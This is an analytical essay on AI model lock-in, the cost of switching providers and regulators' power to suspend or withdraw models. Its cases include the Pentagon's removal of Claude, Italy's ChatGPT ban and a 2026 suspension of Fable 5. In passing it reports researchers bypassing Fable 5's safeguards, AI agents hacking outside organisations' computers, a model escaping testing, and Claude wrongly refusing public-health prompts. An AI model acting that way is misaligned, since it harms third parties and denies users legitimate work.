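The Pentagon's threats show how much it wanted Claude. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth warned that the department might exclude Anthropic as a security risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The second threat makes sense only if Claude was hard to replace. But the department's dependence on Claude does not fully explain the limits, which were already in the first military terms, before the department relied on the model.

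Officials feared that Anthropic had a stronger kind of power than it seems to have had. Michael suggested that a rogue developer could "poison the model" or train it to ignore instructions. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic could alter, watch or shut down a model once the military had it. Anthropic could refuse to supply the next version, but the harm from that would grow slowly as rivals improved.

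A model can also refuse a request without anyone at the company intervening. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a supplier able to withhold or restrict important technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. This is a good argument against depending on one supplier but a weaker one for singling out Anthropic, because the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can inspect. Testing before deployment can find many unwanted refusals, whoever made the model.

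The Pentagon had far more leverage over Anthropic than its spending alone gave it. Its 2025 agreement with the company was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. Anthropic told the court that the full set of restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least twenty times the agreement's yearly value, because military contractors would have to stop doing business with it. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about the measures. An ordinary customer can withdraw only its own business, so most deployers would have less leverage than this case suggests.

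The government narrowed the reach of the measures in court. Its lawyers said the designation under the first law did not stop contractors from using Claude for other customers, or even from using it under a general licence to write software for a military system, according to the legal briefing *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. By then some contractors had begun to move away from Claude. One company that had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a rival model.

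Axios reported that one side also saw the dispute as a useful way to set the tone for talks with three other suppliers, OpenAI, Google and xAI. This only partly worked. According to Scientific American, OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's terms, then hastily added surveillance safeguards like those Anthropic had wanted after a backlash from its staff and the public, which included the consumer boycott. Public pressure thus helped secure some of the protections that Anthropic had failed to win through bargaining.

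Michael now says it was a mistake to rely on any one company's model, and he wants several providers on identical terms. That would protect the military from a supplier that fell behind or behaved carelessly. It would also reduce the leverage of a supplier that was more cautious than the rest, because the department could move the disputed work to another approved model the same day. Anthropic might have kept its limits longer if the Pentagon had never noticed how dependent it was.

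A supplier can still regain some power if its model has abilities that rivals lack. In April, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency was starting to use Anthropic's new Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In June, parts of the agency lost access to a later version, Mythos 5, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*.

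### If the model had been unsafe

The Pentagon removed Claude because of its terms of use, not because anyone had found a safety defect. It could therefore keep using the model for months, even to help select targets, while it prepared replacements. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with an orderly handover, and Trump threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help.

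The seven-month migration is a poor guide to how the department would cope with a model that leaked secrets or deceived its users. Such a model would have to be replaced faster, because each month it ran alongside its successor would prolong the danger. If the department had found such a defect in March 2026, it would have had to choose between using a dangerous model in wartime and having no model on its classified networks.

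With several approved models, the department could drop one much faster, but only if it kept the others ready. Engineers would have to maintain and test each workflow on at least two models, and staff would need practice with each. Suppose this costs $1 million a year for one system, and losing its only model without warning would cost $20 million. A spare model is then worth paying for if the chance of a sudden loss is above 5% a year. Before 2026 the Pentagon had no spare for its classified work. By February it was negotiating with three possible suppliers, but its dispute with Anthropic had already begun.

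## Regulators ordering a model off the market

A regulator's order to withdraw a model applies to everyone in its territory at once, unlike the Pentagon's order to remove Claude, which applied to one customer that could set and extend its own timetable. If high switching costs make the regulator reluctant to give the order, a provider may come to count on that reluctance.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

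On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see other people's chat histories and personal details. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy (Liguori and Foco, 2023, *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*). The authority had given no public warning. OpenAI could not run ChatGPT for Italians without processing their data, so it blocked Italian internet addresses on 31 March. ChatGPT was only four months old, but Deputy Prime Minister Matteo Salvini soon complained that Italian companies and start-ups had lost a work tool.

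OpenAI and the Garante met on 5 April. By 7 April OpenAI had offered to cooperate and asked the authority to lift the order, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The authority then set conditions, most due by 30 April. They included an age check to keep out children under 13 and teenagers without parental consent, and a publicity campaign on radio, television and elsewhere about the use of personal data in training (Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023)).

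OpenAI reopened the service on 28 April. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* lists the changes OpenAI had made: a fuller privacy notice, a form for users to keep their chats out of training, and a way to have inaccurate personal information erased. None of these required retraining the model, which helps explain why the suspension lasted only four weeks.

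### What the suspension cost

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) gave the first estimate, using data on more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a new software release fell by about half on the first two working days of Italy's ban and then recovered. But only about 2.4% of these users published a release on an ordinary day, and broader measures of their output did not change significantly.

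The same researchers have since replaced that result in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which used data on over 36,000 people, added Spain to the comparison, and found no significant effect on overall output. Users who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later did slightly more without ChatGPT. Their chance of doing productive work on a given day rose by about 2 percentage points, from a base of 23%, and project owners accepted more of their code. Longer-standing users closed fewer "issues", the bug reports and requests that programmers work through. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing novices down. But account age is a rough guide to experience, and the study covers only the first four working days of the ban, by the end of which the novices' gain was already shrinking.

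These results are weak evidence of what happens when people lose a model they know well. Italian programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built with OpenAI's technology, and many Italians looked for ways around the block. On the first working day of the ban, searches for virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location, rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point scale. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, an anonymity network, rose by about 9% over the week. *Beyond Code* (2025) found that the searches returned to their earlier level once the ban ended. Search data don't measure how many people got around the ban, and many employers forbid such tools on their networks.

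The effect on share prices was much larger. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared Italian companies with similar companies elsewhere in Europe. During the ban, shares of Italian companies whose work ChatGPT could do or speed up fell about 9% behind those of less exposed companies, and smaller and newer companies were affected most. The Italian market as a whole did not move significantly.

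Lost work during the month without ChatGPT can explain at most a small part of the 9% fall in these companies' value. A company worth 15 times its yearly profit earns about 0.6% of its value in a month, so it should lose no more than that even if it makes no profit for a month. Share prices also did not rebound in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors still doubted the long-run prospects of such companies under European privacy rules. If so, most of the 9% fall reflects investors' fear of future orders, and a regulator could reduce that loss by making its orders more predictable.

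The group's later published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu et al., 2025), gives better evidence of lost work. It compares financial analysts in Italy with foreign analysts covering the same companies. The Italian analysts issued fewer profit forecasts during the ban, and forecasts became less accurate. The effects were stronger among analysts whose earlier reports suggested they had used AI, as one would expect if the harm from a withdrawal depends on how much people relied on the model.

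### Later national blocks

In January 2025 the Garante also ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. The next month, South Korea's privacy authority had DeepSeek's app removed from app stores but let existing users keep using it, and downloads resumed in April. Neither measure could withdraw the model itself, because DeepSeek's models are open and companies that hosted their own copies could keep using them.

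In January 2026 Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines temporarily blocked xAI's Grok after people used it to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. All three restored access within weeks. Little is documented about what users did in the meantime, but they had close substitutes such as ChatGPT, which was also available to people who lost DeepSeek's app. Italians who lost ChatGPT in 2023 could not switch to Google's Bard, because it did not reach the EU until that July.

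### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The most far-reaching order so far came from the United States. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave selected security partners Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Three days later the US government ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that the directive is unpublished and its legal basis unstated.

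Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic objected that older models, including its competitors', could find the same vulnerabilities, but it trained a new filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the filter also stops more harmless coding requests than before. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day.

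*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, published in November 2026, treats the suspension as a natural experiment. It compares the share of proposed code changes that projects accepted from people who used Fable 5 in Claude Code, as they lost the model and then regained it, with the share accepted from a control group. Its title states its general conclusion. If that holds for the suspension, the order did little to reduce programmers' output. But this was a very mild test of switching costs, because the programmers had used Fable 5 for only three days, too short a time to form habits, and many went back to Opus 4.8, a familiar model from the same provider that worked with the same harness.

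### The powers regulators now have

*Article 93* of the European Union's AI Act says the European Commission may ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and it can make the provider's promises binding instead of ordering a withdrawal.

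These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission says it prefers informal talks on compliance and may use its formal powers if those talks fall short. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the Commission's first formal requests for information to 24 August, and Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that more than 30 providers received one. On 11 September, after a series of incidents in which OpenAI's agents misused or attacked other organisations' computers, a Commission spokesman said publicly that the Commission could withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases".

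By October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) asked whether the Act covers a model that escapes from its testing environment. Lawyers dispute the Act's reach, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Even if the Act applies, the power to withdraw a model suits such cases poorly. Withdrawing a model still in testing would disrupt no customers, but regulators cannot withdraw a model that is not yet on the market.

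The US Congress has not yet given any agency a comparable power over AI models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals that would let the government block dangerous models: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. The MONITOR Act would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Anthropic objected to the June directive but said it supports a power to block unsafe models if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process.

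### When a threat to withdraw is believable

A regulator gains from withdrawing a model only if the expected harm it avoids is greater than the disruption it causes. Suppose 200,000 people use a model at work, and each produces work worth $6,000 a month. If each loses 17.5% of one month's work in relearning, which is the 21-unit loss from the earlier example, the cost is $1,050 per person and $210 million in total. A regulator that weighs costs and benefits will leave the model alone if its expected harm is below $210 million. A provider that foresees this can save money on testing without risking withdrawal, as long as the expected harm stays below that amount.

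Harm may grow with the number of users too. Suppose the model does $100 of harm per user each month and would otherwise stay in use for a year. Withdrawing it avoids $1,200 of harm per user at a cost of $1,050 per user, which is worthwhile whether the model has 200,000 users or 20 million. At $80 a month, withdrawal avoids only $960 of harm per user and is not worthwhile at either size. The number of users cancels out, so popularity alone does not make a model too costly to withdraw.

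The depth of people's habits affects whether withdrawal is worthwhile. If they had built so much around the model that relearning cost each of them $2,100, withdrawal would no longer be worthwhile at $100 of harm a month. A lack of substitutes matters even more. If each person would produce 120 units a month with the model they know but only 90 without any AI, each would lose 30 units, or $1,500, for every month without a replacement. The table applies these assumptions to several kinds of order.

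| Order | Loss per user | Loss for 200,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| 19-day suspension, equally good substitute | $190 | $38 million |
| Permanent withdrawal, equally good substitute | $1,050 | $210 million |
| Three-month suspension, no substitute | $4,500 | $900 million |

The short suspension causes little loss because relearning takes six months, and people who get their old model back within 19 days avoid most of it.

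A temporary suspension is especially useful when the evidence is uncertain. Suppose there is an even chance that a fault is real, and a real fault would do $400 million of harm. Leaving the model alone has an expected cost of $200 million, and withdrawing it permanently costs $210 million. Suspending it for 19 days of testing costs $38 million. If the tests clear the model, it returns; if they confirm the fault, the regulator makes the withdrawal permanent at a further cost of $172 million. The expected total is $124 million, well below either alternative. Italy and the United States both suspended first and settled the conditions for a return afterwards, although neither had published a calculation like this.

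The number of users does matter when the expected harm does not depend on it. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack, for example, can sign up whether the model has ten thousand customers or ten million. If the expected harm from such attacks is $500 million, withdrawing the model is worthwhile with 200,000 users but not with two million, who would together lose $2.1 billion. Lock-in therefore protects a large provider most from action over harm to third parties, which is also the harm its customers give it the least reason to prevent.

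Substitutes may also be scarcer when everyone needs them at once. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* notes that the rush of users from Fable 5 could have slowed Opus 4.8 or tightened its usage limits. If rivals have too little computing capacity for all the displaced users, some of those users will be in the table's bottom row for a while.

The benefit of withdrawing a model is only the difference in harm between that model and whatever people use instead. If the substitute does $30 of harm per user each month, replacing a model that does $100 avoids $840 per user each year, and the order is no longer worthwhile. Anthropic made this kind of objection in June. If other public models could find the same vulnerabilities, removing Fable 5 gave almost no protection against that misuse. People can also get around a national block, and an EU withdrawal would not stop someone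 elsewhere from using the model to attack a European hospital.

A regulator might accept a loss on one order to make its next threat more believable. Suppose an order costs $210 million and avoids only $150 million of harm. If it also persuades four other providers to prevent $20 million of harm each, the total benefit rises to $230 million, which exceeds the cost. But the benefit from deterring other providers comes later, while displaced users complain immediately, as GPT-4o's users did. An official who will soon leave office has little reason to wait for that benefit.

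A government may also be too quick to withdraw a model if most of the disruption falls on people abroad, whose losses it may not count. The American directive targeted foreigners, whereas Italy's authority imposed the disruption on its own citizens. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

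Regulators have so far been more willing to act than the pessimistic argument predicts, but they have acted when doing so caused little disruption. ChatGPT was four months old when Italy suspended it, and Fable 5 had been out for three days when regulators acted against it. No regulator has yet withdrawn a model that many companies had used in their daily work for years.

### The comparison with banks

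Governments faced a similar problem with large banks. In 2008 the United States let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail, and governments responded to the panic that followed by rescuing other institutions. A bank that expects a rescue can take larger risks, and investors will lend to it at lower interest rates because they expect the public to bear the losses. A provider has a similar advantage if withdrawing its model would be too disruptive, but users and other people bear the harm.

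The United States responded by trying to make bank failures less damaging. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the largest banks to write "living wills", plans for winding themselves down without public money. Regulators can reject a plan, demand a better one and impose stricter limits on a bank that doesn't produce it. In 2016 they found the plans of five of the largest American banks not credible.

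A similar plan for an AI model would identify the customers whose work cannot stop, the model each would move to, and the computing capacity that model would need. It would also explain how customers could take their stored data with them. The provider knows some of this, but only deployers know which of their tasks are urgent, so they would have to write part of the plan.

Withdrawing a model should be easier than closing a bank in several ways. One bank's failure can bring down others through unpaid debts and panic, while a provider that loses one model can keep its other products running, as Anthropic did in June. A regulator can also restore a model after three weeks, which is rarely possible with a failed bank. But moving users to a replacement is harder. Authorities can transfer deposits to another bank over a weekend and the customers' money works as before, whereas a claims clerk's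 knowledge of when to distrust a particular model can't be transferred to a new one.

Banking also shows that a government may not use the plan it has prepared. Swiss authorities had a plan for winding down Credit Suisse, but when the bank was close to collapse in March 2023, they instead arranged a takeover by its rival UBS, with public guarantees. A government may decide that using its plan is too risky, especially if nobody has tested it.

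### Making an order less disruptive

A regulator can limit the disruption by banning only the dangerous use. With the new filter on Fable 5, for example, customers kept the model and lost only some security and coding requests. But a restriction stays partial only if the provider can apply it. The June directive covered only foreign nationals, but it became a complete shutdown because Anthropic could not identify them. South Korea closed DeepSeek's app to new users and let existing users keep it, which requires less of the provider. This leaves existing users exposed, but it keeps the disruption from an eventual full withdrawal from growing.

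Advance notice lets people practise with a new model before they lose the old one. Suppose three months' notice would cut the cost of disruption from $210 million to $120 million. If the model does $20 million of harm a month, notice is worthwhile because it saves $90 million and allows $60 million of extra harm. If the model does $40 million of harm a month, the extra harm is $120 million, which exceeds the savings, so the regulator should act at once. Notice therefore makes more sense for a model that gives mediocre medical advice than for one that helps people attack power stations.

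A tested fallback reduces disruption without prolonging the harm. Cornelißen advises developers to write their software so that changing models requires only a configuration change, and project managers to rehearse a move to a second provider or a self-hosted model at least once. If this preparation cut the loss per user from $1,050 to $350, withdrawing the model would cost $70 million, and the provider's slack would fall by $140 million.

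Deployers will probably prepare less than the public would want. Suppose a company with 50 of the 200,000 users would spend $5,000 a year to rehearse switching to a fallback model, and that this would save it $35,000 if a regulator withdrew its main model. If the chance of withdrawal is 2% a year, the expected saving is only $700, so the company sensibly doesn't rehearse. If all 4,000 companies of that size rehearsed, they would spend $20 million a year in total, and the threat of withdrawal would constrain the provider far more. No single company has a reason to count that benefit, which is an argument for requiring rehearsals, at least where an interruption would endanger people. Rehearsals help only if the fallback has spare capacity and doesn't share the fault that led to the withdrawal.

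Stopping a model causes the least disruption before release, because nobody relies on it yet. Users miss any improvements it would have offered, but they keep the model they already use. The US government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, and OpenAI released it more widely in July. A June executive order also created a standing process for government review of advanced models before release.

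Reviewing models before release cannot replace the power to withdraw them, because some faults appear only in use. Anthropic, government testers and outside groups spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, but the Amazon researchers still found a way around them within days. Regulators may also abuse the power to approve models or make mistakes in using it. *Fable's Return and Fallout* warns that companies could capture the approval process and leave only a few models able to pass.

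A regulator can also fine the provider, which doesn't disrupt users' work. The threat of a fine is therefore more believable than the threat of a withdrawal, and it can remove much of the slack. For a provider with $30 billion in yearly revenue, the EU's maximum fine of 3% is $900 million. If there is a 25% chance that a regulator would discover the fault and impose the maximum, the expected fine is $225 million, slightly more than the $210 million of slack. Independent audits would raise that chance. For a provider with $1 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum is only about $30 million, and most of the slack remains.

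Fines are capped, even though the harm from a dangerous model may be unlimited. They also take time to impose, and the model stays in use in the meantime. The regulator still has to be able to turn a model off when a fault is already doing serious harm.

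## Rules and tools that make it easier to leave a provider

A regulator can make a future model withdrawal less disruptive by requiring providers to let customers leave with their data. The same rules help customers who want to leave for their own reasons. But portability applies to data and settings, and much of the work of changing models is engineering and relearning.

### What the Data Act requires

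The EU's Data Act sets switching rules for "data processing services", which broadly means cloud computing. Most of these rules took effect on 12 September 2025. Providers can require at most two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave, and then normally have 30 days to complete the move, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *EU Data Act* (2025). Providers must also support customers who want to run two services side by side.

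Since January 2024, providers have been allowed to charge customers no more for switching than it costs the provider, and from 12 January 2027 they can charge nothing. *EU cloud switching fees end in January* (Nordqvist, 2026) points out that ordinary service fees and the customer's own migration costs will remain. If an insurer has 2 terabytes of claims files and its provider charges 9 cents a gigabyte to take them out, the ban saves the insurer $180. If adapting its software to a new model takes $40,000 of engineers' time, as in the earlier example, the ban makes almost no difference to whether it switches. The Act still allows early termination fees, which could easily exceed $180.

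It is not settled whether access to an AI model counts as a data processing service under the EU Data Act. The Act's definition requires on-demand access to a shared pool of "configurable, scalable and elastic" computing resources. Gauci, in *The EU Data Act and Generative AI*, argues that a model sold to businesses through a metered API is hard to exclude because the customer is essentially buying computing. A consumer chatbot probably falls outside the definition. Gauci compares it to music streaming, which the European Commission's *FAQ Data Act* (2026) excludes because the customer is paying for music. Business versions of chatbots, with their own workspaces and access controls, are somewhere in between. The Commission's guidance is not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice may eventually have to decide.

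Even where the Act applies, the old provider has limited duties. Only companies that rent out basic infrastructure, such as servers and storage, must help customers achieve equivalent results elsewhere. Other providers must offer open interfaces and export data in standard formats, but they do not have to help rebuild the service with the new provider, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data*. Gauci adds that the Act does not give customers access to a model's weights, the numbers set during training. An insurer that fine-tuned a model can therefore take its claims files but not the fine-tuned model.

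The Act may do more to help customers leave cloud companies than to help them leave models. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority reported in July 2025, at the end of its investigation of cloud services, that fewer than 1% of customers switched cloud provider each year. In VentureBeat's survey, 47% of companies had replaced a model within a year. Customers can change models without changing cloud provider because Amazon and Microsoft each offer models from several developers. For example, a company that uses Claude through Amazon can replace Claude and still find it very hard to leave Amazon.

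EU lawmakers are now revising the Act. According to Götz (2026), an April 2026 draft would have exempted many contracts signed before 12 September 2025 from the switching rules, except the rules on charges. The member states agreed on a negotiating position in October, but KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) forecasts that Parliament will not settle its own until February 2027.

### Chatbot users' rights over their data

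Consumers have to rely mainly on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Article 20 entitles people to a machine-readable copy of the personal data they gave a company, and they can ask the company to send it directly to another where that is technically feasible. The AI Downside's *Can You Get Your Data Out of an AI Tool?* (2026) explains that this right covers what a user typed and what the service observed about them, but not what the model inferred or generated. On that reading, a provider could hand over a user's questions but keep the answers and any profile it had inferred. A separate right of access covers inferences about the user, but the provider doesn't have to supply them in a format that a rival's software can load.

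In practice the main chatbots let users download whole conversations, which is more than Article 20 seems to require. Direct transfers between companies are still rare, according to the Data Transfer Initiative's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026). The initiative, a non-profit that works with large technology companies on portability, doubts that companies can still plausibly claim such transfers aren't technically feasible.

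The Digital Markets Act goes further but applies only to "gatekeepers", very large companies that the European Commission designates for particular services. A gatekeeper must give users free, continuous access to the data they provide or generate. For a chatbot, that could mean a live feed instead of an occasional download. Someone who mainly used ChatGPT could keep their data in Claude up to date and practise with both. The Commission can designate virtual assistants, but its first round of designations in 2023 included none. The Open Markets Institute and others have since asked it to add assistants and chatbots.

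The law already helps Google's rivals slightly. Because the Commission designated Google Search, Europeans can pass their search history to a competing assistant, which offsets part of the advantage Gemini gets from its connection to Google's other products. The Commission did not designate Gmail.

Competition authorities have begun to look at lock-in to AI assistants, but so far they have mostly raised concerns. In July 2025, Italy's authority opened an investigation into Meta for building its assistant, Meta AI, into WhatsApp. It worried, among other things, that users would come to depend on the assistant as it learned about them and its answers improved. *Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) argues that as models become interchangeable, large platforms are trying to keep customers through the context they store about them.

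### Import tools and shared standards

Providers that want to win customers have reason to build import tools even if no law requires them. Anthropic had one by early March 2026. Users paste a prompt written by Anthropic into their old assistant, which lists everything it has stored about them, and then paste the list into Claude. Google launched a similar tool on 26 March, along with a way to upload entire chat histories (Sanglaji, *Make the switch*, 2026). Each file can be up to 5 gigabytes, and the import can take up to a day.

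Google's tool for importing ChatGPT data into Gemini was not available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, according to the spring 2026 version of Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*. Yet people there had the strongest legal right to take their data out of ChatGPT.

Shared standards make it easier to move software built around one model to another. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 and OpenAI and Google later adopted, is a common way of connecting assistants to tools and files. Connecting four assistants to ten tools would otherwise take 40 separate connectors, but with MCP each assistant and each tool needs only one implementation, for a total of 14. Programmers can also use a common instruction file, AGENTS.md, to tell coding agents from several companies how to build and test a project. The Data Transfer Initiative's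 *AI & Data Portability* describes a proposed common format for conversation histories.

These standards save companies that use a gateway some of the work that follows a change of model. They don't ensure that the new model will follow the companies' existing instructions or use their tools as well as the old one did.

### One move, item by item

The table lists what a hypothetical consultant has built up over a year of using ChatGPT and what happens to it when they switch to Claude.

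| Built up with ChatGPT | What happens on moving to Claude |
|---|---|
| Past conversations | Download as an archive; Claude takes a summary of memories instead |
| Stored memories | Transfer as text, with some omissions |
| Standing instructions | Copy and paste |
| Documents in projects | Upload again, from the consultant's own copies |
| Links to email, calendar and files | Connect again and grant new permissions |
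| Tuned prompts | Copy, then test and adjust |
| Custom GPTs and scheduled tasks | Rebuild by hand |
| Sense of when to trust the answers | Learn again |

The standing instructions are short, since ChatGPT allows up to 1,500 characters on free accounts and 5,000 on paid ones (Vonk, 2026, *Which AI assistant?*). The memories are less certain to transfer. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* calls memory import experimental and warns that Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work. The old assistant also writes the list of memories, so the user has to check that it is complete. A provider that wanted to keep its customers could make its assistant list fewer of them.

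Some of what transfers may be wrong for the new model. Anthropic's prompt includes a request for the user's "corrections" to the old assistant's behaviour, which were meant to fix that assistant's faults. If the consultant had told ChatGPT to stop agreeing so readily, the same instruction might make Claude needlessly argumentative.

A successful import could also give the consultant false confidence. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* promises that "your first conversation feels like your hundredth". After the import, Claude may know the consultant's clients and preferred style, but the consultant still doesn't know where Claude makes mistakes, and Marvin's users lost money in a similar position.

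Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* says that there isn't much of a learning curve, which is probably true for someone who asks a chatbot for recipes. Suppose the consultant's work is worth $300 a day, setting everything up again by hand takes one day, and relearning costs $1,050, as in the earlier example. An import that takes a few minutes cuts the total from $1,350 to about $1,050, or by 22%. For someone who uses a chatbot mainly as a diary, moving the history could be nearly all the work of switching, and the same tool would remove most of it.

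### Does portability make people switch?

There is no good evidence yet on whether import tools make AI users more likely to switch providers. Anthropic's tool appeared within days of the boycott of ChatGPT, when Claude was already gaining customers quickly, so its effect is hard to separate from the rest of that growth. Google's tool would make a better test because people in Britain could not use it. If the tool matters, the rate at which ChatGPT users moved to Gemini should have risen more in the United States than in Britain after 26 March. Researchers would need British payment records comparable to the American ones, and would have to allow for anger over the Pentagon agreement, which was probably stronger in the United States.

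Rules that make it easier to leave a provider already exist for mobile phones. In November 2003, American customers gained the right to keep their number when they changed carriers. Minjung Park's *The Economic Impact of Wireless Number Portability* (2011) found that prices then fell by about 1% on plans with the fewest minutes, 5% on medium plans and 7% on the largest. Heavy users had probably given their number to more people, so they had been the most locked in. Sean Lyons's *Measuring the Benefits of Mobile Number Portability* (2006) compared countries and found that portability increased switching and lowered prices where the transfer took less than about five days, but not where it was slower.

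Making it easier to leave a provider may not lead many customers to leave. Since 2013, a British service has moved customers' payments to a new bank within seven working days, but in 2016 the Competition and Markets Authority found that only about 3% of personal customers changed banks in a year. Many evidently stayed for reasons the service did not address, such as inattention or a belief that all banks are alike.

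AI import tools are fast enough to pass Lyons's test. But a new model works differently from the old one even after the user's memories are transferred, whereas a phone with a transferred number works exactly as before. I therefore expect portability to have a smaller effect on people who use AI at work than it had on mobile phone users.

### Will providers invest less in customers they cannot keep?

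Portability shrinks the discounts that firms offer new customers. In the earlier two-period example, cutting the switching cost from 6 to 2 raises the first-period price from 4 to 8 and lowers the second-period price from 16 to 12. A customer who stays for both periods still pays 20 in total, but someone who only wants to try the product pays twice as much. In the chatbot market, free accounts and student plans are the discounts most at risk.

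Providers might also spend less on features whose data customers can move to a rival. Suppose a better memory feature costs $3 per customer to build and earns $5 because customers stay longer. If import tools let rivals take half of that gain, the feature earns $2.50, which is less than it costs, so the provider doesn't build it. This objection is weaker if customers will pay for the feature itself, because the provider then earns something from it however long they stay.

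So far, easier switching seems to have prompted investment in import tools. Google and Anthropic have far fewer paying consumers than OpenAI, so they have more to gain from customers who move. Legal duties are a heavier burden for small companies. The Data Act's switching rules have no general exemption for them, and Latham & Watkins warns that the cost of complying could deter new entrants.

### Whom an easier exit helps

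*How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) argues that safety rankings matter only if people can act on them, and that the freedom to leave is itself a safety feature. This is convincing for the safety of users. A parent who learns that another chatbot is safer for children is more likely to switch if the family can take its chat history along. Easier switching also gives deployers more leverage over the provider, which in Burnat and Davidson's model leads the provider to do more to prevent harm. But it helps protect third parties only when customers already care about their safety.

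Data rights apply whatever a customer's reason for leaving, so they help people who want fewer restrictions as much as they help the worried parent. Someone whose chatbot refuses to help with a fraud can take the half-finished plan to a more permissive chatbot and finish it there. A person attached to GPT-4o could use exported conversations to rebuild the same companion with a provider that does less to discourage dependence.

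Cautious providers would lose somewhat more revenue by delaying a release. If import tools doubled the number of customers who move, the earlier estimate of OpenAI's loss from one delayed release would rise from about 1% of its paying consumers to 2%, or about 1.2% of its revenue.

Moving a chat history also exposes it to another company. Google may use imported chats to train its models, and the download is a readable record of everything the user has told an assistant. Tech and Social Cohesion points out that such a file could endanger someone stopped at a checkpoint in a conflict zone. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, has built a free tool called Selective Memory that flags sensitive conversations on the user's device, so the user can remove them before the move. It requires installing the programming language Python, which will put off most of the people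 who need the tool.

For a regulator considering a withdrawal, portability mainly limits costs beyond relearning. The earlier figure of $210 million for 200,000 workers covered only relearning. If each worker also lost a day of work, worth $300, rebuilding files and settings, the total would be $270 million. Good import tools could save most of the extra $60 million.

Those savings depend on when people can export. Anthropic's method requires the old assistant to answer a prompt, so it fails once the provider has switched that assistant off. Users can download a file without the model, but they still need access to their account, which a national block like Italy's could prevent. An order to withdraw a model should therefore require the provider to keep its export page open after the model is gone.
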